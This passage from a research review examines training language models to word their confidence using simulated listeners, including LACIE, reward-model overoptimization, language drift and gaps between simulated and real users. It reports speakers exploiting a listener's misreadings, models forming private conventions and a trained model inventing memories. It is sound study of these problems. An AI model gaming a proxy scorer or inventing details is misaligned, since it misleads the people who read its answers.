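Models clearly respond to tone. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored hedged answers to job interview questions 0.4 to 1.3 points lower than confident versions, with the largest gap for Llama 3.3 70B. However, the models were rating the candidates rather than their confidence, and some of the confident answers also contained slightly different information. In the survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, tone shifted people's judgments and the model's in the same direction, but the results don't show whether the shifts were the same size.

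Even less is known about length. Ghafouri and colleagues held it constant in their survey, and Tao and colleagues used single sentences. Steyvers and colleagues found that people are more confident in answers with longer explanations. A simulated listener that follows its instructions and judges only the hedges would not share this bias, so it would overestimate how much doubt people take from a long answer containing one "probably".

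The best evidence on level comes from a study that measured reliance rather than readings. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated the Rel-A.I. experiment with models in place of people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI system's answer, including an epistemic marker, and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look it up themselves. People relied on 83 to 90% of answers with strong markers and 6 to 15% of those with weak ones, depending on the subject area.

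Some small models hardly reacted to the markers. Qwen 2.5 0.5B always looked the answer up, while Phi-3.5 mini relied on most answers even when the marker was weak. Qwen 2.5 72B ranked the 15 combinations of subject and marker in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 points. Predicting the overall human average for every combination would have been off by 27 points. All of these models are small or old by current standards, and a stronger one might do better. But Wang and Hu could measure these errors only because they had human rates to compare with, since a rank correlation measures only whether the order matches.

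## What happens to human readers when a speaker is optimised for a mismatched listener?

A speaker trained with a simulated listener learns wording that works on that listener. If people read the same wording differently, the Brier score shows how much the difference costs them. Suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right and that the speaker can attach any marker m from a fixed list. Let l(m) be the simulated listener's reading of the marker and h(m) the average human reading. Apart from the unavoidable p(1 − p), the expected score in training is (l(m) − p)², so a fully trained speaker picks the marker whose l(m) is nearest to p. Human readings play no part in that choice. If people simply adopt their own readings as their beliefs, the avoidable part of their score, averaged over readers, is

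(h(m) − p)² + s(m)²,

where s(m) is the standard deviation of their readings.

### The cost of one badly matched word

For example, a speaker might have to describe an answer with a 52% chance of being right using "unlikely", "possible", "even chance" or "likely". The readings in the table are averages from Petridis and colleagues. Both audiences put "unlikely" and "likely" too far from 52%, which leaves "possible" and "even chance".

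| Marker | Simulated listener's reading | Its error | Human reading | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 51% | 1 point | 37% | 15 points |
| "even chance" | 50% | 2 points | 50% | 2 points |

The speaker picks "possible". Compared with "even chance", this improves the simulated listener's score by 0.0003 but worsens people's score by 0.022, about 70 times as much. Band and colleagues trained with a different proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the listener gives to the true answer. In this example, that rule leads to the same choice.

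An advantage of 0.0003 is too small to affect training quickly. Scores on single answers depend heavily on luck, so it would take more than 4,000 answers at this level to detect the difference between the two words. A speaker might keep whichever word it already preferred. But the advantage grows with p. If the simulated listener reads "likely" as 75%, "possible" is the best choice for every answer between 50.5% and 63%. At 58%, the advantage would be detectable in fewer than 200 answers, and people's average reading would be 21 points too low.

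The average reading also hides which readers are misled most. In the earlier example with two groups of readers, those who take "possible" to mean 50% are 2 points from the truth, while the 29% who take it to mean 5% are off by 47. The average squared error across readers is 0.064, almost three times the squared error of the average reading.

These figures come from one study, and another suggests the opposite error. In the medical comparison by Jackson and colleagues, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability than chatbots did, so a speaker trained with those chatbots would lead people to trust answers containing the word too much.

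### Wrong levels and wrong order

The simulated listener in the example gets the order of the expressions wrong as well as their levels. It puts "possible" one point above "even chance", while people put it 13 points below. The speaker therefore says "even chance" at 48% and "possible" at 52%, and people trust the worse answer more. A one-point gap between averages is weak evidence that models in general rank the two expressions differently from people, but a speaker trained with one particular listener will follow that listener's ranking.

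Mismatch does much less harm when people and the simulated listener rank the markers in the same order. Suppose the simulated listener reads three markers as 30%, 55% and 80%, people read each one 10 points lower, and the speaker's answers are right 30%, 55% and 80% of the time. People's AUROC is unaffected, but each of their readings is 10 points too low, which gives them an ECE of 0.10 and adds 0.01 to their Brier score.

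Readers also still make many accept-or-reject decisions correctly. Suppose a reader accepts an answer if its chance of being right seems higher than a cut-off t. This is the best policy for someone who gains 1 − t from accepting a right answer and loses t from accepting a wrong one, because accepting is then worth p − t on average. The reader decides wrongly only if t lies between h(m) and p, and the average loss is then the distance between t and p. With a cut-off of 60%, the reader in the example correctly accepts only the third group of answers. With a cut-off of 50%, the reader still rejects the middle group, although those answers are right 55% of the time, and loses 0.05 per answer.

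If readers' cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is

(h(m) − p)² / 2,

which is half of what the misreading adds to the Brier score. The Brier score therefore suits an audience whose stakes vary widely. Any one reader may lose nothing at all, or several times the average.

Training on accept-or-reject decisions can also be insensitive to the overall level of the listener's probabilities. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.66, the median of their simulated listener's probabilities. If the listener had rated every answer 10 points higher, the median would also have risen 10 points and the decisions would have been the same. A uniformly too trusting listener therefore doesn't affect a method like this, but the method can't correct the overall level of people's beliefs either.

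For common words, the mismatch is probably a minor problem. If a large recent model reads "likely" about 5 percentage points higher than the average person does, the mismatch adds 0.0025 to people's average squared error. Disagreement between readers of that word adds about 0.017, nearly seven times as much. The risks are larger for words such as "possible", and for the many longer phrases for which nobody has compared the readings of models and people.

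### A listener with its own beliefs

So far, the listener has given each marker the same reading whatever the claim. Belem and colleagues found that models read a phrase as more confident when they believe the claim that goes with it. A simple way to include this is to write the reading as l(m) + b(claim), where b is positive for claims that the listener believes and negative for claims that it doubts. The speaker's best marker is now the one whose l(m) is nearest to

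p − b(claim).

The speaker therefore over-hedges claims the listener believes and under-hedges claims it doubts. People who don't share the listener's beliefs lose b² on each answer, even if they read every marker as the listener does. This result is derived mathematically and still needs to be tested on a trained speaker. The derivation assumes one value of b for each claim, but the measured bias varied a great deal between phrases.

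If two answers each have a 70% chance of being right, and the listener adds 10 points to the first and subtracts 10 from the second, the speaker will word the first as 60% and the second as 80%. People who take those figures at face value will trust the second answer more, though both are equally likely to be right. If the second answer had only a 60% chance of being right, the speaker would word it as 70%, and people would trust the worse answer more. In general, people rank two answers in the wrong order when the listener favours the better one by more than the gap between their chances of being right. Unfortunately, the speaker also exaggerates its confidence in the claims that the listener model rates as doubtful.

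A speaker can learn this pattern only if it can predict what the listener believes. This is easiest when both are the same model. But the listener then mostly believes the answers the speaker is sure of, which makes the effect milder. Suppose b rises evenly from −10 points for answers that are certainly wrong to +10 for answers that are certainly right. The speaker then words a 90% answer as 82% and a 10% answer as 18%. Both sound closer to 50% than they should, but answers are still ranked correctly by how likely they are. A listener from a different model family is more likely to disagree with the speaker about individual claims, and so more likely to disrupt that ranking.

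Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran into this problem. They told their listener to ignore its prior knowledge, but it struggled to do so, especially when the speaker and listener were the same model. They therefore replaced the answer in each reply with a placeholder. This should remove most of the bias, although a listener may still infer the answer from the surrounding details.

### When the speaker can write anything

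A real speaker can write any sentence it likes, and a search through many sentences tends to find those that the listener misjudges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest version of this effect. Suppose that the score used in training equals the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. The share of any apparent gain that is real is then

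V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true score and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the true score, 80% of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, more optimisation always helps, though by less than the training score suggests.

Their experiments produced a worse result. A large reward model, which rates the quality of replies, played the part of people, and smaller reward models learned to imitate its preferences. Optimising against a small model at first raised the large model's score but eventually lowered it. One method was to generate many replies and keep the one that the small model rated highest. With this method, the true gain followed

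d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the small model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised output has moved from the original model's. The gain is largest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance nothing is left of it. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning did not change this trade-off and worked much like stopping early.

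More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. The best achievable gain rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling what a thousand comparisons achieved would take a trillion comparisons. A similar limit might apply to a simulated listener trained on human readings, though nobody has tested this.

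Unlike in these experiments, a program checks each answer when confidence wording is trained, so making a wrong answer sound right doesn't improve the speaker's score. If the listener knows only what the wording conveys, the expected score (lower is better) can't fall below p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. Once a speaker reaches this minimum with ordinary words, strange wording can't improve its score.

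But the score does not penalise them either. Two sentences that the simulated listener reads as 60% get the same score, even if people read one as 60% and the other as 30%. A listener that uses its own knowledge also removes the floor, which is why switching from "probably" to "possible" raised the score in the earlier example.

Language drift is the movement of a trained model's language away from human usage. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found that models that start out with natural language can drift far from it when they are rewarded only for success at a task. In *Calibrate your listeners!* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021), a speaker had to describe one of three images so that a fixed listener could pick it out. The table gives the speaker's success with new sets of images.

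| Speaker's vocabulary | With the training listener | With a different listener |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens, mainly for shapes and colours | 90% | 80% |
| About 51,000 general tokens | 94% | 36% |

Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. With the larger vocabulary, only 1% of the speaker's output came from the smaller one, and the rest was mostly nonsense. The training listener had learned from sensible descriptions but was just as confident about nonsense, so the speaker could score well without making sense to anyone else. A speaker could exploit a simulated listener in the same way if that listener gave a firm probability to a hedge it had rarely encountered.

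*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes pragmatic drift, in which people and trained models interpret the same sentence differently. This is harder to notice than nonsense. In one experiment, the speaker could only choose between captions that people had written for the target image, so every sentence was fluent and true. The speaker and listener trained together. When training left their image processing unchanged, the listener picked the right image 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training changed the image processing too, the listener improved to 96% while people fell to 88%. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both the target and the other image, and the listener still picked the right one because the two models had developed a private convention.

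The fall from 92% to 88% could be partly chance, but the listener's improvement clearly didn't carry over to people. Confidence wording can drift in the same way, because a sentence containing "possible" reads normally whether the word stands for 37% or 51%. A fixed listener can't develop a convention with the speaker, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that success with a fixed listener predicted success with people better. But the speaker can still adapt to a fixed listener's mistakes. One of their speakers reached 93% with the fixed listener used to train it and 86% with people.

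### Gains with simulated users and with real ones

Larger recent studies have compared simulated users with real ones in ordinary conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The first two rows of the table give scores out of 100 from the same model judges that supplied the training reward. The last row shows how often the 283 participants in a study preferred each trained assistant to the original on writing tasks.

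| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and 12 points with the other, but produced no clear gain with people. A small gain is possible, since the confidence interval around 50.6% reaches 54.9%. In a separate automated test, the choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Expressing confidence in words is probably closer to the open-ended tasks, because its success depends on how a reader responds. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator produced significantly better assistants, but using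 a larger model as the role-player did not.

Simulated users can make a task easier than real ones do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to volunteer complete information and stay polite when things went wrong. People expressed uncertainty in 7.3% of their messages, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o as a simulated user and 3.0% for UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to imitate users.

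UserLM-8B also scored poorly on overall similarity to people, which is surprising because Suh and colleagues did well with a simulator built in much the same way. Zhou and colleagues think such models do poorly because they have trouble following complex role-playing instructions. If that is right, a simulator may resemble people in open conversation and still fail at a scripted task, so its performance in one setting is little evidence of how it will perform in another.

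The errors run in both directions. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, the model gave much higher marks for how human the agent seemed but slightly lower ones for completing the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulations overestimated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Subtracting a constant from every score would not fix either problem. Their study included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The gap between a simulated listener's readings and people's may likewise depend on who reads the answer.

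A simulator is easier to exploit when its behaviour varies little. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the range of behaviour in 24 simulators and in real users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent's rewards rose faster and higher when its simulated user ran at a low temperature, which the paper interprets as a sign of over-optimisation. A simulated listener that always interprets a phrase the same way is an extreme case of this lack of variety.

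These experiments measured preferences and task completion, not the probabilities that people infer from hedges. They show that a large gain in simulation can disappear when the listeners are people, but they don't show how often this happens with expressions of confidence.

Testing a trained speaker with a second simulated listener is an easy way to catch some failures. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator looked weaker with the fine-tuned one before any person had used it. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses this kind of test on a larger scale. Agents trained with its purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with all nine user models that neither group had met in training. But all nine were also simulators, and testing with a second listener can reveal only errors that the two listeners don't share. For example, if both read "possible" as about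 51%, a speaker that used the word for answers with a 52% chance of being right would pass the test.

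## Does training against a listener that accepts or rejects answers help people?

Training against a simulated listener helped people in what appears to be the only human test of it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran the test to evaluate LACIE, their method for training a speaker on a simulated listener's decisions. People accepted 32 of the speaker's wrong answers before it was trained and 17 afterwards, and they accepted nearly as many right answers as before. But the test was small, and part of the gain may have come from the speaker saying "I don't know" more often. People and models can agree on what that phrase means even if they interpret "I think" or "probably" differently.

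### From one question to training pairs

The speaker in the human test was Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, it wrote ten replies of one or two sentences, with instructions to show how confident it was and why. A second prompt extracted the final answer from each reply, and a program checked it against the known answer.

Mistral-7B also played the listener. The researchers prompted it to pretend that it knew nothing about the world and to accept an answer if it sounded confident. The prompt included two examples, one from a speaker who was "100% sure" (accept) and one from a speaker who had "no idea" and was guessing (reject). The researchers asked the model whether it accepted each answer and counted the answer as accepted if the probability of "yes" was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

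Even so, the listener tended to accept any answer it would have given itself, so the researchers replaced each exact mention of the answer with a placeholder. Hiding the answer also makes the listener less like a person. Someone who doesn't know which month a battle took place in can still reject "Tuesday" as an answer, but a listener that sees only a placeholder can't.

One of the paper's test questions is which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise". The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. The replies and probabilities below are invented to show how LACIE would turn such a question into training data.

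| Reply | Answer | Listener's probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It was definitely *Dangerous Minds*." | right | 0.90 | accept |
| B: "Maybe *Dangerous Minds*, but I'm guessing." | right | 0.40 | reject |
| C: "It was *Batman Returns*. I saw it at the cinema." | wrong | 0.85 | accept |
| D: "I think it was *Batman Returns*, but I'm not sure." | wrong | 0.35 | reject |

LACIE ranks A and D joint first because the listener judges both correctly. B ranks above C because the researchers consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one. This ranking gives five types of pair: A over B, A over C, B over C, D over B and D over C. The researchers used 2,757 pairs of each type, 13,785 in all, for preference fine-tuning.

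Before training, Mistral-7B confidently gave the wrong film, *I'm Your Woman*. After training, it answered "a Batman movie", which was also wrong, but it expressed little confidence, so a reader would know to look it up.

### What the pairs reward

Together, the five types of pair push the speaker towards sounding doubtful. Two of them (B over C and D over C) favour a reply that the listener rejects over one that it accepts, and only one (A over B) does the reverse. Even a speaker that could not tell which of its answers were right would therefore probably learn to sound less sure. One type, D over B, favours a wrong answer over a right one when both sound doubtful.

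Accept-or-reject decisions also give the speaker little reason to express fine differences in confidence. The researchers later gave their human participants a scoring scheme with the same ranking: 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right one and −1 for accepting a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average scores are

sounding sure: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

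sounding unsure: (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p.

Sounding sure scores higher when p, the chance that the answer is right, is above 4/7, or about 57%. A speaker that maximised this score would therefore use the same tone for an answer with a 60% chance of being right as for one with a 95% chance.

Two tones can still tell readers a lot. Suppose the speaker's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and readers know that answers are right 29% of the time in the unsure tone and 79% of the time in the sure one. The tones would then improve readers' Brier score by about 73% as much as perfectly graded wording could. The lost detail matters most to readers with high stakes. A reader who wants to check every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right would have to check them all, because even answers in the sure tone are right only 79% of the time.

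### Gains with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used a base version of each, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat version, which has also learned to follow instructions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models to prefer right answers to wrong ones, without a listener. The Mistral-7B listener then judged every speaker's answers to 1,000 new trivia questions. The table gives the results for the base versions. A refusal is a reply that contains no answer, such as "I don't know".

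| Speaker | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, LACIE | Refusals, untrained | Refusals, correctness only | Refusals, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1% | 9% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 13% | 12% | 33% |

LACIE raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 points over the untrained base models and 13.3 points over training on correctness alone. The chat versions gained 12.7 and 11.7 points. For one of them, Llama 3 8B, training on correctness alone, without a listener, gave an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for LACIE.

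ECE fell by an average of 7.8 points for the base models, but this result is harder to interpret because the listener's number is its probability of saying "yes" to an answer that sounds confident, not an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. When the researchers tried Llama 3 8B as the listener, its probabilities were generally much higher than Mistral-7B's, so the same replies could have a good ECE with one listener and a poor one with the other.

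Using the same listener in training and testing could also have inflated the AUROC gains. Mistral-7B labelled the training pairs, helped to select which saved version of each speaker to keep, and judged the final test. In an appendix, Llama 3 8B replaced it in training, and Mistral-7B's AUROC as a speaker rose from 0.54 to 0.65, a gain of 11 points instead of 20. The untrained speaker's scores are identical in both tests, which suggests that the original listener still did the judging. If so, only about half of the gain remained when the speaker was trained with one listener and tested with another. The researchers conclude that LACIE is robust to the choice of listener, which seems to overstate this result.

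A prompt can achieve some of the same effect without training. In 2023, Tian and colleagues proposed having models state their confidence as a number. For Mistral-7B, those numbers had an AUROC of 0.73, almost the same as LACIE's 0.74, though their ECE was three times as high. LACIE's advantage in AUROC was clearer on the 70B model, at 0.80 against 0.69.

### The human test

For the human test, the researchers chose 100 new trivia questions, half of which the untrained Mistral-7B had answered correctly. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, accepted or rejected answers from the untrained model and the LACIE-trained model. The researchers excluded cases where workers said they already knew the answer, which left 79 replies from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one.

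| Speaker | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

People accepted 76% of the untrained speaker's wrong answers and 41% of the trained speaker's. For right answers, the rates were 84% and 81%. One can convert such decisions to an AUROC by treating every accepted answer as more trusted than every rejected one and counting ties as half. This gives

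AUROC = (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2,

which rises from 0.54 to 0.70. With the simulated listener, Mistral-7B's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. The comparison is rough, because the simulated figures use probabilities instead of decisions, and because the researchers picked the human-test questions to cover a wide range of listener probabilities. Still, it suggests that most of the gain in ordering carried over to people.

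The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few replies. If each decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in accepted wrong answers would be about 15 to 55 percentage points. For right answers, it would run from a 20-point fall to a 15-point rise. So LACIE very probably reduced misplaced trust, but the evidence that it left acceptance of right answers unchanged is much weaker. Both intervals are probably too narrow, since all the decisions came from five people and one unusually trusting worker could have shifted the totals.

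The workers were also not typical readers. To qualify, they had to give the expected decision on four practice items, two with confident wording and two with clearly unconfident wording. The main task included similar items as attention checks, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed one. This screening is sensible quality control for paid online work, but it selects people who follow much the same rule as the simulated listener, which makes transfer look easier than it would be with the general public. The instructions also described the speaker as a "teammate" in a trivia game, not as a chatbot.

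### Decisions without probabilities

Workers were told to reject any answer they thought less than 50% likely to be right. An acceptance therefore suggests that the worker's estimate was above 50%, but doesn't show whether it was 55% or 99%. (The scoring scheme implied a cut-off of 57%, but pay didn't depend on the score.) Workers also used a slider to show how sure they were of each decision and rated how convincing the teammate was. The paper reports no results from either, so it can't show whether people's estimates were too high or too low.

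People seem to have accepted replies more often than the simulated listener did. They accepted 80% of the untrained speaker's replies and 60% of the trained speaker's, while the simulated listener accepted about 62% and 36% in the main test. Different cut-offs and questions may explain some of this gap. Wang and Hu found a much larger gap using a chat version of Mistral-7B and a different prompt. The model relied on strongly worded answers only 8 to 30% of the time, depending on the subject, whereas people did so 83 to 90% of the time. As explained earlier, LACIE's median cut-off makes its training largely insensitive to such gaps.

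The simulated listener's acceptance of Mistral-7B's right answers also fell from 76% to 55% after training, while people's barely changed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call this promising, and for users it is. But the simulated listener predicted people's behaviour poorly here, and it happened to err by overstating the harm from training.

### How much of the gain is "I don't know"?

None of the replies in the training data was a refusal, yet the trained Mistral-7B refused a quarter of the test questions. One reason may be that the training pairs pushed it towards doubt overall. It refused mostly questions that the untrained model had got wrong. The untrained model had been right on only 33% of the refused questions, compared with 62% of the others. For every 1,000 questions, about 253 refusals replaced some 168 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Even without hedges, the refusals therefore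 removed 37% of the speaker's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones.

With the simulated listener, the number of accepted wrong answers fell from 250 to 109 per 1,000 questions. Refusals alone would have cut the number to about 158, roughly two-thirds of the total reduction, if the listener had been equally likely to accept the untrained speaker's wrong answers whether or not the trained speaker later refused to answer those questions. This assumption is plausible because the untrained speaker sounded about equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

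The paper doesn't report how many refusals were in the human test. If the rate was the same as in the main test, about 20 of the trained speaker's 78 replies were refusals, and nearly all of them would be among the 24 "wrong" replies that people rejected. Excluding refusals from the 41 replies counted as wrong would leave 21 actual wrong answers, of which people accepted 17, or 81%. Since people had accepted 76% before training, changes in how the speaker worded wrong answers would not have helped them. With ten refusals, the figure would be 55%, still a clear improvement. The lower number of refusals seems more likely, because when the researchers examined 100 examples by hand, they described refusals on "several" wrong ones and also found more hedging there.

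A well-placed refusal is useful to the person asking, so the benefit is still real. But the refusals matter when judging whether a simulated listener reads hedges enough like people do. The best evidence that LACIE also improves wording comes from the chat version of Llama 3 70B, whose refusals rose only from 2% to 5% while its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.70. However, people never judged that model's replies.

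Refusals may also explain part of LACIE's success on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With LACIE, Mistral-7B's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone. But an answer of "I don't know" contains no false claim, and the model's informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

### The missing comparison

People didn't see replies from the speaker trained on correctness alone, so the human test can't show what the listener contributed. The simulated results for Mistral-7B suggest that this matters:

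| Speaker | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 370 | 115 | 250 |
| Correctness only | 258 | 286 | 139 |
| LACIE | 252 | 173 | 109 |

Training on correctness alone achieved almost four-fifths of LACIE's reduction in accepted wrong answers. Its main drawback was that the simulated listener rejected far more right answers. People were much less inclined than the simulated listener to reject right answers from the LACIE-trained speaker, so this drawback might have been smaller with people.

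The workers received $1.66 for each batch of 20 replies, so judging the 200 replies cost about $17 before bonuses and fees. The researchers could have run a larger test for a few hundred dollars, adding the missing speaker, asking for probabilities and collecting several judgments of each reply.

### Detail as a sign of confidence

LACIE's speaker learned to signal confidence through detail as well as hedges. In the 100 examples, the trained model gave slightly more detail than the untrained one when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in a preregistered experiment with 308 participants that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A speaker that leaves out supporting details when it is unsure therefore removes a misleading cue. The same experiment found that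 people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves or when the model gave sources. Training against a listener that judges only tone does not reward the speaker for giving sources.

The details may be false. Mistral-7B invented memories both before and after training, such as having learned about an event at school. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that LACIE does nothing to make such statements true, and they suggest penalising them. They also warn that the trained model can be annoying. Asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it gave the right answer with 100% confidence and added "Duh". Finally, they note that the ranking of outcomes may not match what users want, especially where a useful answer matters more than a safe one.

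### Successors and related human evidence

There appears to be no published replication of LACIE with new human participants. The closest successor, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has a different goal, which is to train speakers to write reasoning that other models can follow. Two of LACIE's three creators worked on it. Three listener models receive the first part of the speaker's reasoning, without its final answer, and complete it. The speaker earns a reward whenever a listener reaches the same answer.

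In their experiments, gains were smaller with a single listener or with listeners that were too alike, which fits the drop in AUROC when LACIE's training and test listeners apparently differed. Rewarding the speaker only for agreement with the listeners lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points for one model and 2.2 for the other. Adding correctness to the same reward worked poorly, so the researchers trained for it in a separate step. LACIE combines both goals in one ranking, and its mix of pairs may involve a similar conflict between them.

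*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), from the same group, trains the listening model to decide when to accept another speaker's persuasion and when to resist it. Models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good arguments, and models trained only to accept it became worse at resisting bad ones. A simulated listener trained mainly to reject wrong answers might likewise reject too many right ones.

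A larger human study gives some idea of how much hedges could help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) asked 210 people to judge recorded moves in a puzzle in which a person describes pieces and an AI model picks them. When participants saw only the model's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones.

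Poelitz and colleagues could put those hedges in the right places because they already knew which moves were wrong. When they placed the same hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, the hedges could do more harm than good. LACIE's fall from 76% to 41% is almost as large as the fall they achieved with full knowledge of the errors, even though Mistral-7B had no such knowledge. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but this is another reason to suspect that refusals, or chance in a small sample, account for part of the result.

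## Does training against a listener that gives probabilities help people?

Training a speaker on the probabilities that a simulated reader infers from its text also made the probabilities that people inferred better calibrated. In the human test by Band and colleagues, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.163 for a speaker trained without a reader and 0.116 after further training with one. But the speaker stated much of its confidence as percentages, which should be easy for both people and models to read, so the test shows little about whether the training would also help people when the speaker uses hedges such as "probably".

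### Calibrated for which reader?

The speaker in this experiment writes a paragraph that the reader later uses to answer a question. For example, a doctor might read a model's case note and then choose a diagnosis. Band and colleagues represent the reader as a function that takes the question and the paragraph and returns a probability for every possible answer. The speaker counts as calibrated only with respect to that reader. The strictest definition of calibration covers the full set of probabilities, but the experiments measure a weaker version that covers only the answer the reader gives the highest probability.

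Calibration of this kind guarantees that a reader who can either answer or say "I don't know" does best by treating the forecasts as the true probabilities, and can calculate the average loss from mistakes in advance. The guarantee doesn't extend to a reader who interprets the same paragraphs differently, so a speaker calibrated for a model is calibrated for people only to the extent that people make the same forecasts.

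### From sampled paragraphs to a reward

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on trivia questions that they had turned into requests for a paragraph. The training had three stages:

1. **Learning to state confidence.** For each of 10,000 questions, Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2, a larger model from Anthropic, merged them into one and worded the confidence of each claim according to how many of the eight contained it. Llama 2 then learned to write such summaries directly.
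2. **Building a reader.** The speaker from the first stage wrote paragraphs for up to 20,000 other questions, and Claude 2 forecast the answers from those paragraphs. Two small models learned to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each of them a probability. Together they form the surrogate reader.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The speaker wrote paragraphs for a further set of 40,000 questions and received a reward based on the surrogate reader's forecasts.

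The reward for a paragraph is

log f(y) − λ|1 − S|,

where f(y) is the probability that the surrogate reader gives to the true answer y, S is the sum of its probabilities for all the answers, and λ is a constant, set to 5. The first term is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the speaker has a 60% chance of being right and only two answers are possible. Wording that leads the reader to 60% earns −0.67 on average, while wording that leads to 95% earns −1.23. LACIE's accept-or-reject decisions gave a speaker no reason to distinguish these two levels of confidence.

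The second term is needed because the surrogate reader judges each answer separately, so its probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Without this penalty, the speaker would get the highest possible reward by writing a paragraph that made the reader give every answer 100%. Inflating the probabilities until they sum to S adds at most log S to the reward, while the penalty subtracts λ(S − 1). Since log S is always smaller than S − 1 when S is above 1, inflation lowers the total reward for any λ greater than 1. A separate penalty discourages the speaker from drifting too far from the model that the first stage produced.

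This speaker was trained against a surrogate reader that stands in for Claude, which in turn stands in for people. The trivia questions also stand in for the decisions that people actually face. The part of the surrogate reader that assigns probabilities began as a copy of the speaker, and LACIE's listener was least able to ignore its own knowledge in that kind of pairing.

Claude also wrote the summaries in the first stage, and its forecasts determined which of the five most promising saved versions of the speaker became the final one. It then served as the simulated reader in the main tests. A good result with Claude therefore shows that the surrogate reader imitated Claude well enough, but is weak evidence about any other reader.

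### Results with Claude and with people

The main comparison is with a version of Llama 2 trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, without any confidence statements. Claude read paragraphs on 11,313 trivia questions, and people read paragraphs on 1,008 of them.

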